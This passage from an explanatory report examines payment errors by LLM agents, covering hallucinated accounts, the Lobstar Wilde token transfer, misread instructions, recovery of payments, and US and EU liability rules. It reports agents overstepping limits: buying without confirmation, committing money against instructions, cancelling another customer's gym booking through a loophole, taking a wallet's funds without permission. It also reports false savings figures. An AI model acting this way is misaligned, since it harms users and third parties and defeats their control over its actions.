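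A false statement can also persist, because the agent may save it in notes for later sessions. For example, the agent may write that a supplier confirmed its new bank details by telephone when no call took place. In the next session, the agent has no reason to doubt the note and may pay several invoices using those details.

### The invented account in Project Vend

Anthropic observed both problems in 2025, when it let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set up the experiment, called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a messaging service. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had hallucinated.

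The agent put the invented account in a message, and a customer who followed the instructions would have entered it into Venmo themselves, so a check on the agent's own tool calls would have missed it. Anthropic does not say how long this went on, whether the account belonged to anyone, or whether any customer sent money to it. The case therefore shows how a hallucination could misdirect a payment, but does not establish that anyone lost money.

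The agent also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. On 31 March 2025 it hallucinated a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs named Sarah. The next day, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never happened. A payment agent might similarly record an approval that nobody gave.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent customer records, a view of what each item had cost and a tool for creating payment links. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and Anthropic considered this one of the most effective changes. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

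The payment links may have helped with the Venmo problem. Anthropic introduced them so that the agent could collect money before ordering goods, but a link from a payment tool also means the model doesn't have to write out an account name. Anthropic's report on the second phase mentions no further invented accounts. However, the models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment, so one cannot tell which change was responsible.

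Anthropic still didn't trust the agent to spend money alone, so it withheld access to a payment interface and made the agent ask a person before each purchase. It also added a second agent as a manager, but the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, which is a reason not to rely on one copy of a model to catch another's hallucinations. The project still led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

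### Lobstar Wilde's transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. In February 2026 it tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of tokens but gave him all the tokens it held. These tokens are units of a cryptocurrency, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model produces. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which the agent's creator later wrote under the name pashpashpash, reconstructs what happened.

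He had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after it and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged for money in its replies.

Then the agent's session crashed. One of its tool calls had a name longer than the 200 characters the model provider allowed, and the provider rejected every request that included it. Since the software sent the whole conversation with each request, the session could not continue. Normally, when a conversation grew too long, the software prompted the agent to save important facts to a file and then summarise the older messages. That process needed a working model, so it failed too.

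The creator started a new session. The agent's files survived, including its personality and list of tools, but the conversation did not. The agent had never recorded the gift of 52 million tokens in a file. Its creator told it to read its old conversations, and from these it learned that it used to send tokens to beggars, but not how many tokens its wallet held.

A user then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its own tokens and checked its balance only after the purchase. It treated the full balance of 52 million tokens as the amount it had just bought and sent them all.

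The creator writes that knowledge of the gift existed only in the crashed session, but also that the agent read transcripts of its old conversations. The agent may therefore have had access to the information and missed it, in which case better storage alone would not have prevented the mistake.

Press reports offered a different explanation. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) attributes the transfer to an apparent technical error that sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350* (ITC.ua, in Russian) relays one user's suggestion that the software had read millions as thousands.

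The numbers roughly fit a decimal error. If 52 million tokens were worth 250,000 dollars, 300 dollars would have bought about 62,000, or a little more than a thousandth of the holding. The error could have occurred when the agent read the balance. If it read 52,000 instead of 52 million, it could reasonably have believed that the wallet held only its new purchase. The decimal point could also have been misplaced in the amount to send, but that amount would then have matched the wallet's whole balance only by coincidence.

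The creator's version is more likely, because he could examine the agent's files and the user on X was guessing. But the creator had an interest in the story, since publicity increased trading in the token and each trade paid a fee into the agent's wallet.

The agent's own explanation is even less reliable. According to ForkLog, the agent wrote that it had meant to send four dollars, although the request was for 4 SOL and it had just spent about 300 dollars. This may have been a joke or another false statement, but either way, an agent's description of its own mistake is poor evidence of what went wrong.

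Estimates of the loss vary just as widely. According to ITC.ua, the tokens were worth about 250,000 dollars at the market price when the agent sent them and about 442,000 at a later peak. The creator estimates roughly 450,000. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and received around 40,000 dollars. The larger figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the price of the latest trade, but there were too few buyers for 5% of the supply, so the price fell as he sold. It would also have fallen if the agent had tried to sell, so 250,000 dollars is a poor measure of what the agent lost.

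### Was it a hallucination?

Whether the transfer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. It fits the broad definition because the agent acted as if 300 dollars had bought 52 million tokens, which was false and unsupported by its evidence. Under the categories in *Agent-Diff*, it looks more like forgotten state followed by an unchecked guess. The 52 million token balance and the recipient's address were both real, but the agent drew a wrong inference from the balance because it lacked one fact about the past.

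The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes the transfer to the agent misinterpreting the request. This is the least convincing explanation, since the agent bought roughly the amount the user had asked for and went wrong afterwards.

The label matters because a company that records the case as hallucination may wait for a model that scores better on tests like *AA-Omniscience*. A model trained to say when it doesn't know something might well have told the shop's customers that it did not know the Venmo account. That training would not necessarily have helped Lobstar Wilde, which had just looked up its balance and had no obvious reason to report it as uncertain.

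The two errors also need different checks. Comparing each account number with a list of approved ones would catch the invented Venmo account, but not Lobstar Wilde's error, which involved a correct address and a real balance. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have shown Lobstar Wilde how many tokens it had bought, but this check cannot detect a false account number. A company that classifies both incidents as "hallucination" could fix one and believe it had fixed both.

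## Misreading broad instructions

Agents sometimes misread requests. The OECD explains Lobstar Wilde's transfer this way, but the explanation fits that case poorly. Misreadings usually start with an underspecified instruction, meaning that several actions would satisfy it but the person would accept only some of them. An accounts-payable agent told to "sort out the Lindner account" could pay the open invoices, query them with the supplier or close the account. The employee who typed the instruction would probably object to closing the account.

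*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an instruction is underspecified when its words and the available context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. Taken literally, this covers almost every instruction, since an agent told to pay an invoice may check the supplier and the order in either sequence. For payments, it makes more sense to call an instruction underspecified only if it leaves room for an unacceptable action. The definition rightly includes context, though. "Pay Lindner" is clear if the supplier has one open invoice, but unclear if it has three and the company disputes one.

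An agent can misread a broad instruction without hallucinating or breaking a stated rule. For example, an agent told to save money might cancel a contract that its user wanted to keep, even if it was right about the contract, the fee and the saving. Breaking a stated rule is a different failure. Willison (2026) quotes a user who told OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails anyway.

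### "Reduce our supplier costs this month"

Suppose the finance manager types this to the accounts-payable agent, which can schedule payments, write to suppliers and manage orders and subscriptions. Many actions would satisfy the words:

| Action | Apparent saving | Unstated limit it may cross |
|---|---|---|
| Pay October's invoices in November | Less money leaves the account this month | The company wants to pay on time and keep its discounts |
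| Cancel a software subscription | The monthly fee stops | Another department needs the software, or the contract has an exit fee |
| Switch to a cheaper paper supplier | Each box costs less | The company has promised Lindner Papier a minimum volume |
| Order less material | The next bills are smaller | The factory must not run out |
| Demand a discount from every supplier | Some suppliers agree | The owner is negotiating with one of them already |

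Delaying the payments may not save anything. Say invoices for 60,000 euros are due on 28 October and the agent pays them on 2 November. October's payments fall by 60,000 euros, but the company still owes the money, so its costs haven't changed. If the suppliers offered 2% off for payment on time, the delay costs the company 1,200 euros.

In accounting terms, the agent confused costs with payments. The words "this month" make that confusion more likely, because renegotiating a contract takes longer than changing a date. The agent's tools also affect the result. If it can change only payment dates, delaying payments is the only way it can appear to have done what the manager asked.

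Pressure for a result may make matters worse. Fortune reports that Ilan Twig of the travel company Navan wanted an agent, working as a virtual finance chief, to cut travel spending. He tried rewards and penalties without success, then warned it of "deadly serious" consequences. The agent then proposed savings of $500,000. Twig was about to implement the proposal when he rechecked it and saw that it relied on the same method as before. A false saving is closer to hallucination than to misreading, but a manager who asks only for a lower number could get either.

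### Eggs, Davos and a gym class

In 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs. According to his column, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he gave Operator his logins for grocery delivery services without considering that they also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and a few minutes later his card app alerted him to a purchase. The database's *Incident 1028* lists the amount as $31.43 and describes the original request as a price comparison.

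The instruction was reasonably clear, because comparing prices does not require buying anything. Operator's permissions were too wide, since it could not have made the purchase without a card. But the model was mainly at fault. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order, and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts among its safeguards. OpenAI said in a statement, which the NZ Herald printed with Fowler's column, that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It also promised better detection of ambiguous situations, so misreading may have played a part, but the statement does not establish that Operator took "find" to mean "buy".

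The Davos case involved a much larger sum. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company in San Francisco, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed. According to a New York Times report republished by The Star (2026), the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about 31,000 dollars). Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros just to attend, according to an excerpt of the report quoted by beSpacific.

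The Times reported that the agreement went against Heyneman's original instructions, which makes it at least partly disobedience and puts the model at fault. Misreading may also have played a part, since a request to arrange a speech implies some budget, and an agent that doesn't know the budget may assume that any price will do. The permission was also too wide, in a way that a company could easily overlook. The agent only needed to be able to send messages in Heyneman's name overnight to create a bill for 24,000 francs, even without access to a bank account. Whether he legally owed the money is a separate question.

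The gym case involved no payment, but the agent's action was irreversible. In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had used OpenClaw to book gym classes and was fourth on the waiting list for one of them. The agent discovered that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, Andrew moved up to third and asked the agent to put the other person back, but it could not. The details come from Andrew's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post about the incident.

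Whether the instruction was at fault depends on what Andrew typed, and the accounts differ. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the ABC report, in which Andrew asked whether it was possible to move him to the top of the list. The agent could have answered that question with "yes, but only by cancelling someone else's place". In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up, which is an instruction to act. People often phrase instructions as questions ("can you pay this today?"), so an agent cannot treat every question as a request for information.

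The gym's software was clearly at fault, because it gave every customer a permission that none should have had. A commentary in SC Media compares it to a brokerage that displays order limits on the customer's screen but doesn't enforce them on its servers. The model was also at fault, because it tested the flaw on a real person instead of reporting it and stopping. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), connects the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. The agent later told Andrew that it should have been more careful. Perhaps the model could identify the limit but failed to apply it in time, but a model may also apologise just in response to a user being upset.

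A later case is closer to payments, although it too involved almost no real money. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network. After failing to obtain free tokens, it used someone's funded wallet without permission. The task implied that the model had to get tokens somewhere, but not that it could take them from any wallet it could access.

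None of these incidents resulted from a broad instruction alone. Pure misreadings may be less likely to make the news because the agent's actions look sensible. For example, a manager who sees October's payments fall by 60,000 euros may well be pleased with the agent until suppliers complain.

### Whether agents ask or guess

An agent unsure what the manager meant can ask for clarification, but *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes this ability as underdeveloped in LLM agents. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models often settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous query and gave a confident wrong answer. Prompting did not fix this, because the models then either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

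Li and colleagues therefore trained a model with two rewards. One measures how useful the user's reply is. A second model, which stays unchanged during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply:

```
gain = log(probability with the reply) - log(probability without it)
```

If the probability is 20% without the reply and 80% with it, the gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A vague question whose reply raises the probability only to 22% gains about 0.10. The other reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The trained model, with 7 billion parameters, did better on three sets of questions than the strongest competing method, which used a larger model.

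*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification* applies a similar idea to agents that serve simulated shop customers. It scores a question by how far the customer's answer shifts the model's probabilities toward what the customer wants. In its main example, the agent asks for more information after a tool call fails because something is missing. The accounts-payable agent would get no such warning, because a request to pay on 2 November has all its fields filled in and succeeds.

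Both training methods also need a known right answer. If a shop customer wants to return a particular lamp, the researchers can check whether the agent identified it. But a manager who wants lower supplier costs may not have a particular action in mind, so there may be no right answer to check against.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reports uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 at every step, alongside its reasoning and action. Separate scores for the method and the request would be useful in accounts payable, because an agent can be certain how to postpone a payment but quite unsure whether the manager wants it postponed. With a single score, confidence about the method could hide that doubt.

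*LHAW* (2026) tests longer tasks that are more like office work. The researchers replaced complete instructions with underspecified versions and gave the agent a tool for asking the user questions. They ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, three times on each version. They measured the share of runs in which the agent asked at all, the average number of questions, and the performance gain per question. Without the last measure, an agent that asks ten useless questions would look careful.

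One of *LHAW*'s measures of success, pass@3, is too lenient for payments. An agent passes if at least one of its three attempts succeeds, but a company cannot make a payment three times and keep only the best attempt. An agent with an independent 70% chance of guessing the right action on each attempt would pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.3^3), but all three attempts would succeed only 34% of the time (0.7^3).

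The simulated user in *LHAW* can also see the complete original instruction, so the agent can always get the missing information by asking. This is sensible for a controlled test, but it probably makes asking look more effective than it would be with a manager who hasn't yet decided which contracts matter. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents across both models and harnesses, the software around a model that runs its tool calls. If a harness has no way to reach the user, even a model that recognises the ambiguity has to guess or stop.

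Asking has a cost too, so an agent that asks about everything is not much use. Suppose an answer would settle the matter and take 5 euros' worth of the manager's time. The agent should then ask whenever the chance that its guess is unacceptable, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds 5 euros. If a late payment would forfeit a 200-euro discount, it should ask when that chance is above 2.5%. If a cancelled contract would cost 5,000 euros, the threshold is 0.1%. However, an agent that has overlooked the exit fee will get this calculation wrong and see no reason to ask.

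### Would better instructions solve the problem?

One could reply that the manager is to blame. Nobody should tell a program with access to the company's money to "reduce costs" and expect it to guess the rest. For narrow, repetitive work this reply is largely correct. The company can give the accounts-payable agent an instruction like this:

```
Pay an invoice on its due date if
  the supplier is on the approved list,
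  the account number matches the stored one, and
  the amount is within 1% of the order.
Otherwise, ask a clerk.
```

If the agent saves five minutes per invoice, the company recovers even 20 hours spent writing and testing such rules after 240 invoices. The company also learns from this work where the rules are incomplete, because the same kinds of exception keep coming back.

Reducing supplier costs is harder to specify. If the company has 60 suppliers and the manager needs ten minutes for each to write down what the agent may change, writing the instruction takes ten hours. By then the manager has done most of the job by listing the acceptable savings, and the list will change the next month.

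Managers can rule out some of the worst outcomes without specifying everything. "Do not cancel anything and do not pay late" takes a few seconds to type and excludes two of the actions in the table. Managers should write such limits, but they can write only the ones they think of, and people often discover a limit when someone crosses it. Fowler did not consider his saved cards when he handed over his logins, and few people booking a gym class would think to forbid the agent from removing other customers.

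Written limits also work only if the model follows them. Heyneman's instructions did not prevent the agreement in Davos, and the rule about confirmations did not stop Operator from buying eggs. Researchers at Princeton have found that agents may perform differently when only the wording of a task changes. Some payment systems therefore record the user's limits in a mandate, a statement, verifiable by other software, of what the agent may buy or pay.

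The manager could also ask the agent only to list possible savings, with the amount and relevant contract for each, and give it no authority to carry them out. If the agent then suggests paying everyone late, the manager can cross that out. This works only if the agent has no access to the payment and messaging tools while it makes the list, because an agent may describe a real action as a test, as Andrew's agent did with the cancellation.

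## Severity: what makes a payment error costly, and who pays

A bad suggestion from an agent that may only list possible savings wastes a few seconds of the manager's time. If the agent can make payments, the same bad idea may cost the company anything from nothing to more than it earns in a year. The severity of an error is the loss it causes after the company has recovered what it can and paid for the correction. It depends on the amount, whether the company can get the payment reversed, how long the mistake goes unnoticed, and the harm to other people.

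### The components of severity

For the company, these combine roughly as follows:

```
cost = amount wrongly paid x share never recovered
       + cost of correcting the mistake
       + compensation and late fees owed to others
```

Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays Lindner Papier 4,000 euros instead of 400. If Lindner credits the extra 3,600 euros against the next few bills, the company recovers all of it and loses perhaps 20 euros' worth of a clerk's time. But if the agent sends 3,600 euros to an insolvent former supplier, the company has to claim the money back alongside the other creditors. If they recover 10% of their claims, the company loses 3,240 euros.

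Detecting an error early matters mainly because it makes the money easier to recover. Under Citibank's *Terms & Conditions* for online banking, a customer can cancel a future payment until 11:59 p.m. on the day before it is due to be made. A clerk who spots a mistake on Thursday evening can therefore cancel Friday's payment at no cost, but a clerk who spots it on Friday morning may have to ask the recipient to return the money.

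Overpayments tend to go unnoticed for longer than underpayments, and the excess has already left the company's account. A supplier that receives 1.25 euros instead of 1,250 will probably complain within days, but one that receives 12,500 has little reason to report it quickly. If the company checks its bank statements against its invoices once a month, the supplier may have weeks to spend the excess.

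A payment to the wrong account also leaves the intended recipient unpaid. Lindner might charge interest or stop delivering paper. If the agent runs the payroll, an employee may be unable to pay rent. The company's accounts include harm to others only if it pays compensation, so a firm that counts only its own losses will underestimate the severity of its agent's errors.

### How and when a payment can be undone

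Payment methods differ in how soon they reach settlement finality and in what the payer can try afterwards.

| Payment | Chance to stop it | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | The merchant can cancel it before clearing | The merchant refunds it, or the cardholder disputes it through the card issuer, often for up to about 120 days |
| Ordinary bank transfer | Hours or days, if the payer scheduled it or the bank sends it in a batch | In Europe, the payer's bank asks for the money back and the recipient can refuse. In the US batch system, ACH, the sender can reverse duplicates, wrong amounts and wrong recipients within five banking days |
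| Instant payment | Seconds | The payer's bank asks for the money back and the recipient can refuse |
| Blockchain transfer | Seconds to about an hour, depending on the network, and often no practical way to cancel | The payer asks the recipient, if the payer knows who that is |

An ACH reversal can still fail if the recipient has already emptied the account. Blockchain transfers generally can't be reversed, but the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency) can freeze tokens at a particular address. They usually do this in response to crime or a court order. No issuer froze the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away.

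Instant payments are a problem for a company that uses an agent because both can operate when no staff are working. European rules require an instant transfer in euros to arrive within ten seconds at any hour. If the agent sends one to the wrong account at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the payment is final long before a clerk sees it.

Even when a payment is final, most legal systems require someone who received it by mistake to return it, with some exceptions. But the payer has to find the recipient, ask for the money back, and perhaps sue, while the recipient holds the money.

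Card disputes are the most generous procedure for the payer, but they often shift the loss to someone else. According to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), card networks assign the risk of an unauthorised payment to the bank that issued the card if the customer presented the physical card in a shop and the merchant obtained valid authorisation. When there is no physical card, as in any purchase by an agent, liability generally falls on the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant by contract. A small shop may therefore lose the price of the goods when the company gets its refund.

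### 250 euros or 80,000 euros

The following figures are illustrative. An agent that performs 10,000 tasks a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes 50 errors a month. If the tasks are summaries, redoing each wrong one costs 5 euros. If they are payments, the average wrong payment is 4,000 euros and the company permanently loses 40% of the money.

```
summaries:  50 x 5 euros              =     250 euros a month
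payments:   50 x 4,000 euros x 40%    =  80,000 euros a month
```

The agent is equally accurate in both jobs, but its errors cost 320 times as much when it makes payments. Recovering more of the money would narrow the gap, but even if the company got back 95%, it would still lose 10,000 euros a month.

Now add a single wrong payment of 2 million euros, and assume that the company again fails to recover 40%.

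| | Ordinary month | Month with the large error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 51 |
| Error rate | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Amount wrongly paid | 200,000 euros | 2,200,000 euros |
| Loss | 80,000 euros | 880,000 euros |

The error rate hardly changes, but the loss is eleven times as large. The average wrong payment that month is about 43,000 euros, which isn't close to the size of the 50 small errors or the large one.

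If such an error happens once in ten years, it adds 800,000/120, or about 6,700 euros, to the average monthly loss, raising it from 80,000 euros to about 86,700. But the company actually loses 80,000 euros in each of 119 months and 880,000 in the other. In that month it also has to find the full 2 million euros at once, because any recoveries come later. A company that can afford the average loss may not have enough cash to pay its staff that month.

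If the large error has a 1 in 120 chance of occurring each month, independently of other months, a year-long trial has about a 90% chance of missing it ((119/120)^12 ≈ 0.90). A company that uses the trial to calculate its break-even error rate, the rate at which the expected loss equals the gain from automation, will probably set that rate too high.

The 40% is also an average over very different cases. A regular supplier has a good reason to return an overpayment because it wants the next order. Someone who receives 2 million euros from a stranger has no such reason, and might hire a lawyer to contest repayment.

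### Citigroup's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, made an error of this kind without any AI agent. Citibank administered a 2016 loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. According to the federal district court's February 2021 decision, Citibank intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, repaying the principal of the loan, which was not due until 2023.

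The bank's loan software contributed to the error. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. The diversion required entries in three fields, and they filled in only one. The contractor who entered the transaction, the contractor who checked it and the Citibank manager who approved it all believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not state the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning gave them little reason to stop.

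Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about 500 million dollars. The payments matched to the cent what Revlon owed them, and Revlon was in financial trouble, so a lender that returned the money would have exchanged cash for a debt that Revlon might not repay. Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022.

The district court let the lenders keep the money. It applied a rule of New York law called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. In September 2022, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit overturned the decision. It held that the circumstances should have prompted the lenders to ask questions before they kept the money, and that the rule did not protect them because the loan was not yet due.

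Quick detection did little for Citibank, because the payments were final and the recipients wanted to keep them. The bank faced a loss of about half a billion dollars for almost 19 months, from the first court decision until it won on appeal. The cause was an ordinary data entry error. If the same three people had made it in an internal report, someone could have corrected a line. If an LLM agent had made the same error in the payment, the bank would still have faced the same lenders under the same law.

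### Who bears the loss in the United States

US law has separate rules for consumers' bank accounts, credit cards and business transfers. None of them mentions LLM agents, so lawyers have to apply rules written for people.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts, in some cases to 50 dollars if they report the problem quickly. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that this protection does not cover mistakes by a consumer's AI agent, because transfers are presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent the login details.

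The legal text supports this conclusion and is stricter than a presumption. It does not count a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official interpretation, the consumer is fully liable if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given. The regulation also requires banks to correct certain errors, but this mainly helps when the bank departs from its instructions, rather than when it correctly carries out an agent's wrong instruction.

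The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither, so its status is uncertain. The agent could count as the consumer's own tool, in which case the consumer made the transfer, or the company that runs the agent could count as the person who received the password. The consumer seems to bear the loss on both readings, but the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, writes only that the liability limits "may not apply when agents are involved".

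Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, is harder to apply. It generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for the cardholder. According to Mondaq's commentary, this is broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions.

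Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. According to the commentary, consumers have more room here, and merchants should be wary of customers who dislike what the agent chose and call it a failed delivery. However, the regulation refers to acceptance by the consumer "or the consumer's designated agent", and does not cover disputes about the quality of accepted goods. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without permission, a shop that delivered them would have had a good argument that it had delivered what was agreed. The merchant may still lose in practice, because contesting a dispute takes time and too many disputes can lead to penalties or the loss of its card service.

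A business making bank transfers has less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in substantially the same form, a company is bound by the payment orders it authorises. It can also be bound by an unauthorised order if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The company is not bound if it can prove that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through its own systems. A company that connected an AI agent to its payment software would find this very hard to prove.

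Article 4A protects the company more if the company and its bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a check for duplicate payments. If the company follows the procedure but the bank does not, and the bank would have caught the error by following it, the company does not have to pay for the excess, the duplicate or the payment to the wrong recipient. A password procedure does not qualify, because it only establishes who sent the order.

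A hallucinated account number is especially risky under these rules. If the name and number on an order refer to different people, the recipient's bank may generally rely on the number unless it knows about the conflict. Contracts can also explicitly assign the loss to the customer, as Citibank's wire transfer terms do for incorrect account numbers.

### Can a customer cancel the agent's purchase?

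Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have enacted, looks more promising for customers. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood argue that if a shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, the customer can reverse the transaction if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. They also argue that no contract can remove this right.

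They are right that a contract cannot remove it, but the section covers less than they suggest. It applies to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. If a shopper types 100 instead of 1 into a shop's automated ordering system, and the system offers no chance to correct it, the shopper may be able to cancel. To do so, the shopper must notify the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. If the shopper asks for one mug and their own agent orders 100, the shopper has made no such error.

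The UETA section would not help the accounts-payable department either, because it covers only an "individual", meaning a human being. It also would not undo a bank transfer under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, because UETA leaves most matters under that code to the code itself.

General contract law may also let a customer escape a contract that an agent made by mistake. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect, the customer must not bear the risk of it, and either the hotel must have had reason to know of it or enforcement must be unconscionable. A note to the French hotel about the conference in Texas might give it reason to know. An invoice payment contains no such note, and a supplier could easily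 mistake an overpayment for an advance.

### The European Union

European law also puts much of the risk of a wrong account number on the payer. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank that sends the money to the account number in the order has executed the payment correctly, even if the payer got the number wrong. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it does not have to replace it.

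However, since October 2025 an EU regulation has required banks in the euro area to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if the two do not match. If a bank fails to do this and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer. A payer who sees the warning and continues generally loses the right to a refund.

Unlike check digits, a check that compares the payee's name with the account number would catch a number that the agent had copied from the wrong supplier's invoice. The warning goes to the company's software, and a company that lets its agent dismiss such warnings has probably accepted the risk. Businesses that submit many payments in one file may opt out of the check. The check also can't catch the error when the agent chooses the wrong supplier and enters that supplier's correct name and number.

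In most cases, the directive requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A company licensed to initiate payments from customers' bank accounts must compensate the bank if it is responsible for the unauthorised payment, so an agent provider with this licence could owe the bank money. The refund rule doesn't apply if the customer consented to the payment and merely regrets the agent's choice.

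### What banks' terms said in late 2026

In late 2026, several large US banks changed their terms to deal with customers' AI agents, and some banned outside agents from logging in. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of terms effective on 24 November, warns that the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came from the customer. Under the new section, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor them, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

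The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for all actions by people they had authorised to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. The November terms apply a similar rule to software, so the change is smaller than it may appear. Citibank's older online terms likewise let the bank treat any instruction with valid codes as if the customer had signed it.

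Realtid's *Bankerna*, a report in Swedish, describes a more unusual requirement to prove revocation. It says that Wells Fargo customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did and produce it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until the bank has been told. The bank says it requires this because it cannot always see when customers grant or withdraw permission outside its systems. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

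For consumers, who pays may depend more on Regulation E than on the contract. Under the regulation, authority ends once the consumer notifies the bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under the act. A bank could ask a consumer for evidence, but would probably struggle to refuse a refund solely because the consumer had kept none. Business customers don't have these protections.

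Other banks adopted similar terms. JPMorgan Chase's new agreement treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Realtid reports that the bank changed its terms on 27 October, but National Law Review gives their effective date as 1 January 2027, so the bank may have published them before they took effect. Citi told customers that they are responsible for what third-party agents do with their accounts. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* notes that this does not increase customers' liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

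*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports that Ally Bank emailed customers in November to warn that AI services could misunderstand instructions, generate inaccurate information or take unintended actions. The article also reports that the retailer Target treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer.

American Express took the opposite approach for purchases made through its own tools for AI agents. In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, Gebb, an Amex executive, promised that the company would cover errors involving the AI agent. Amex issues cards and runs the network that processes their payments, so it has more control over these purchases than a bank has over an unknown program using a customer's password. But Gebb was speaking to a journalist, and a customer would need to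 check the actual terms to see which errors they cover.

### The agent's provider

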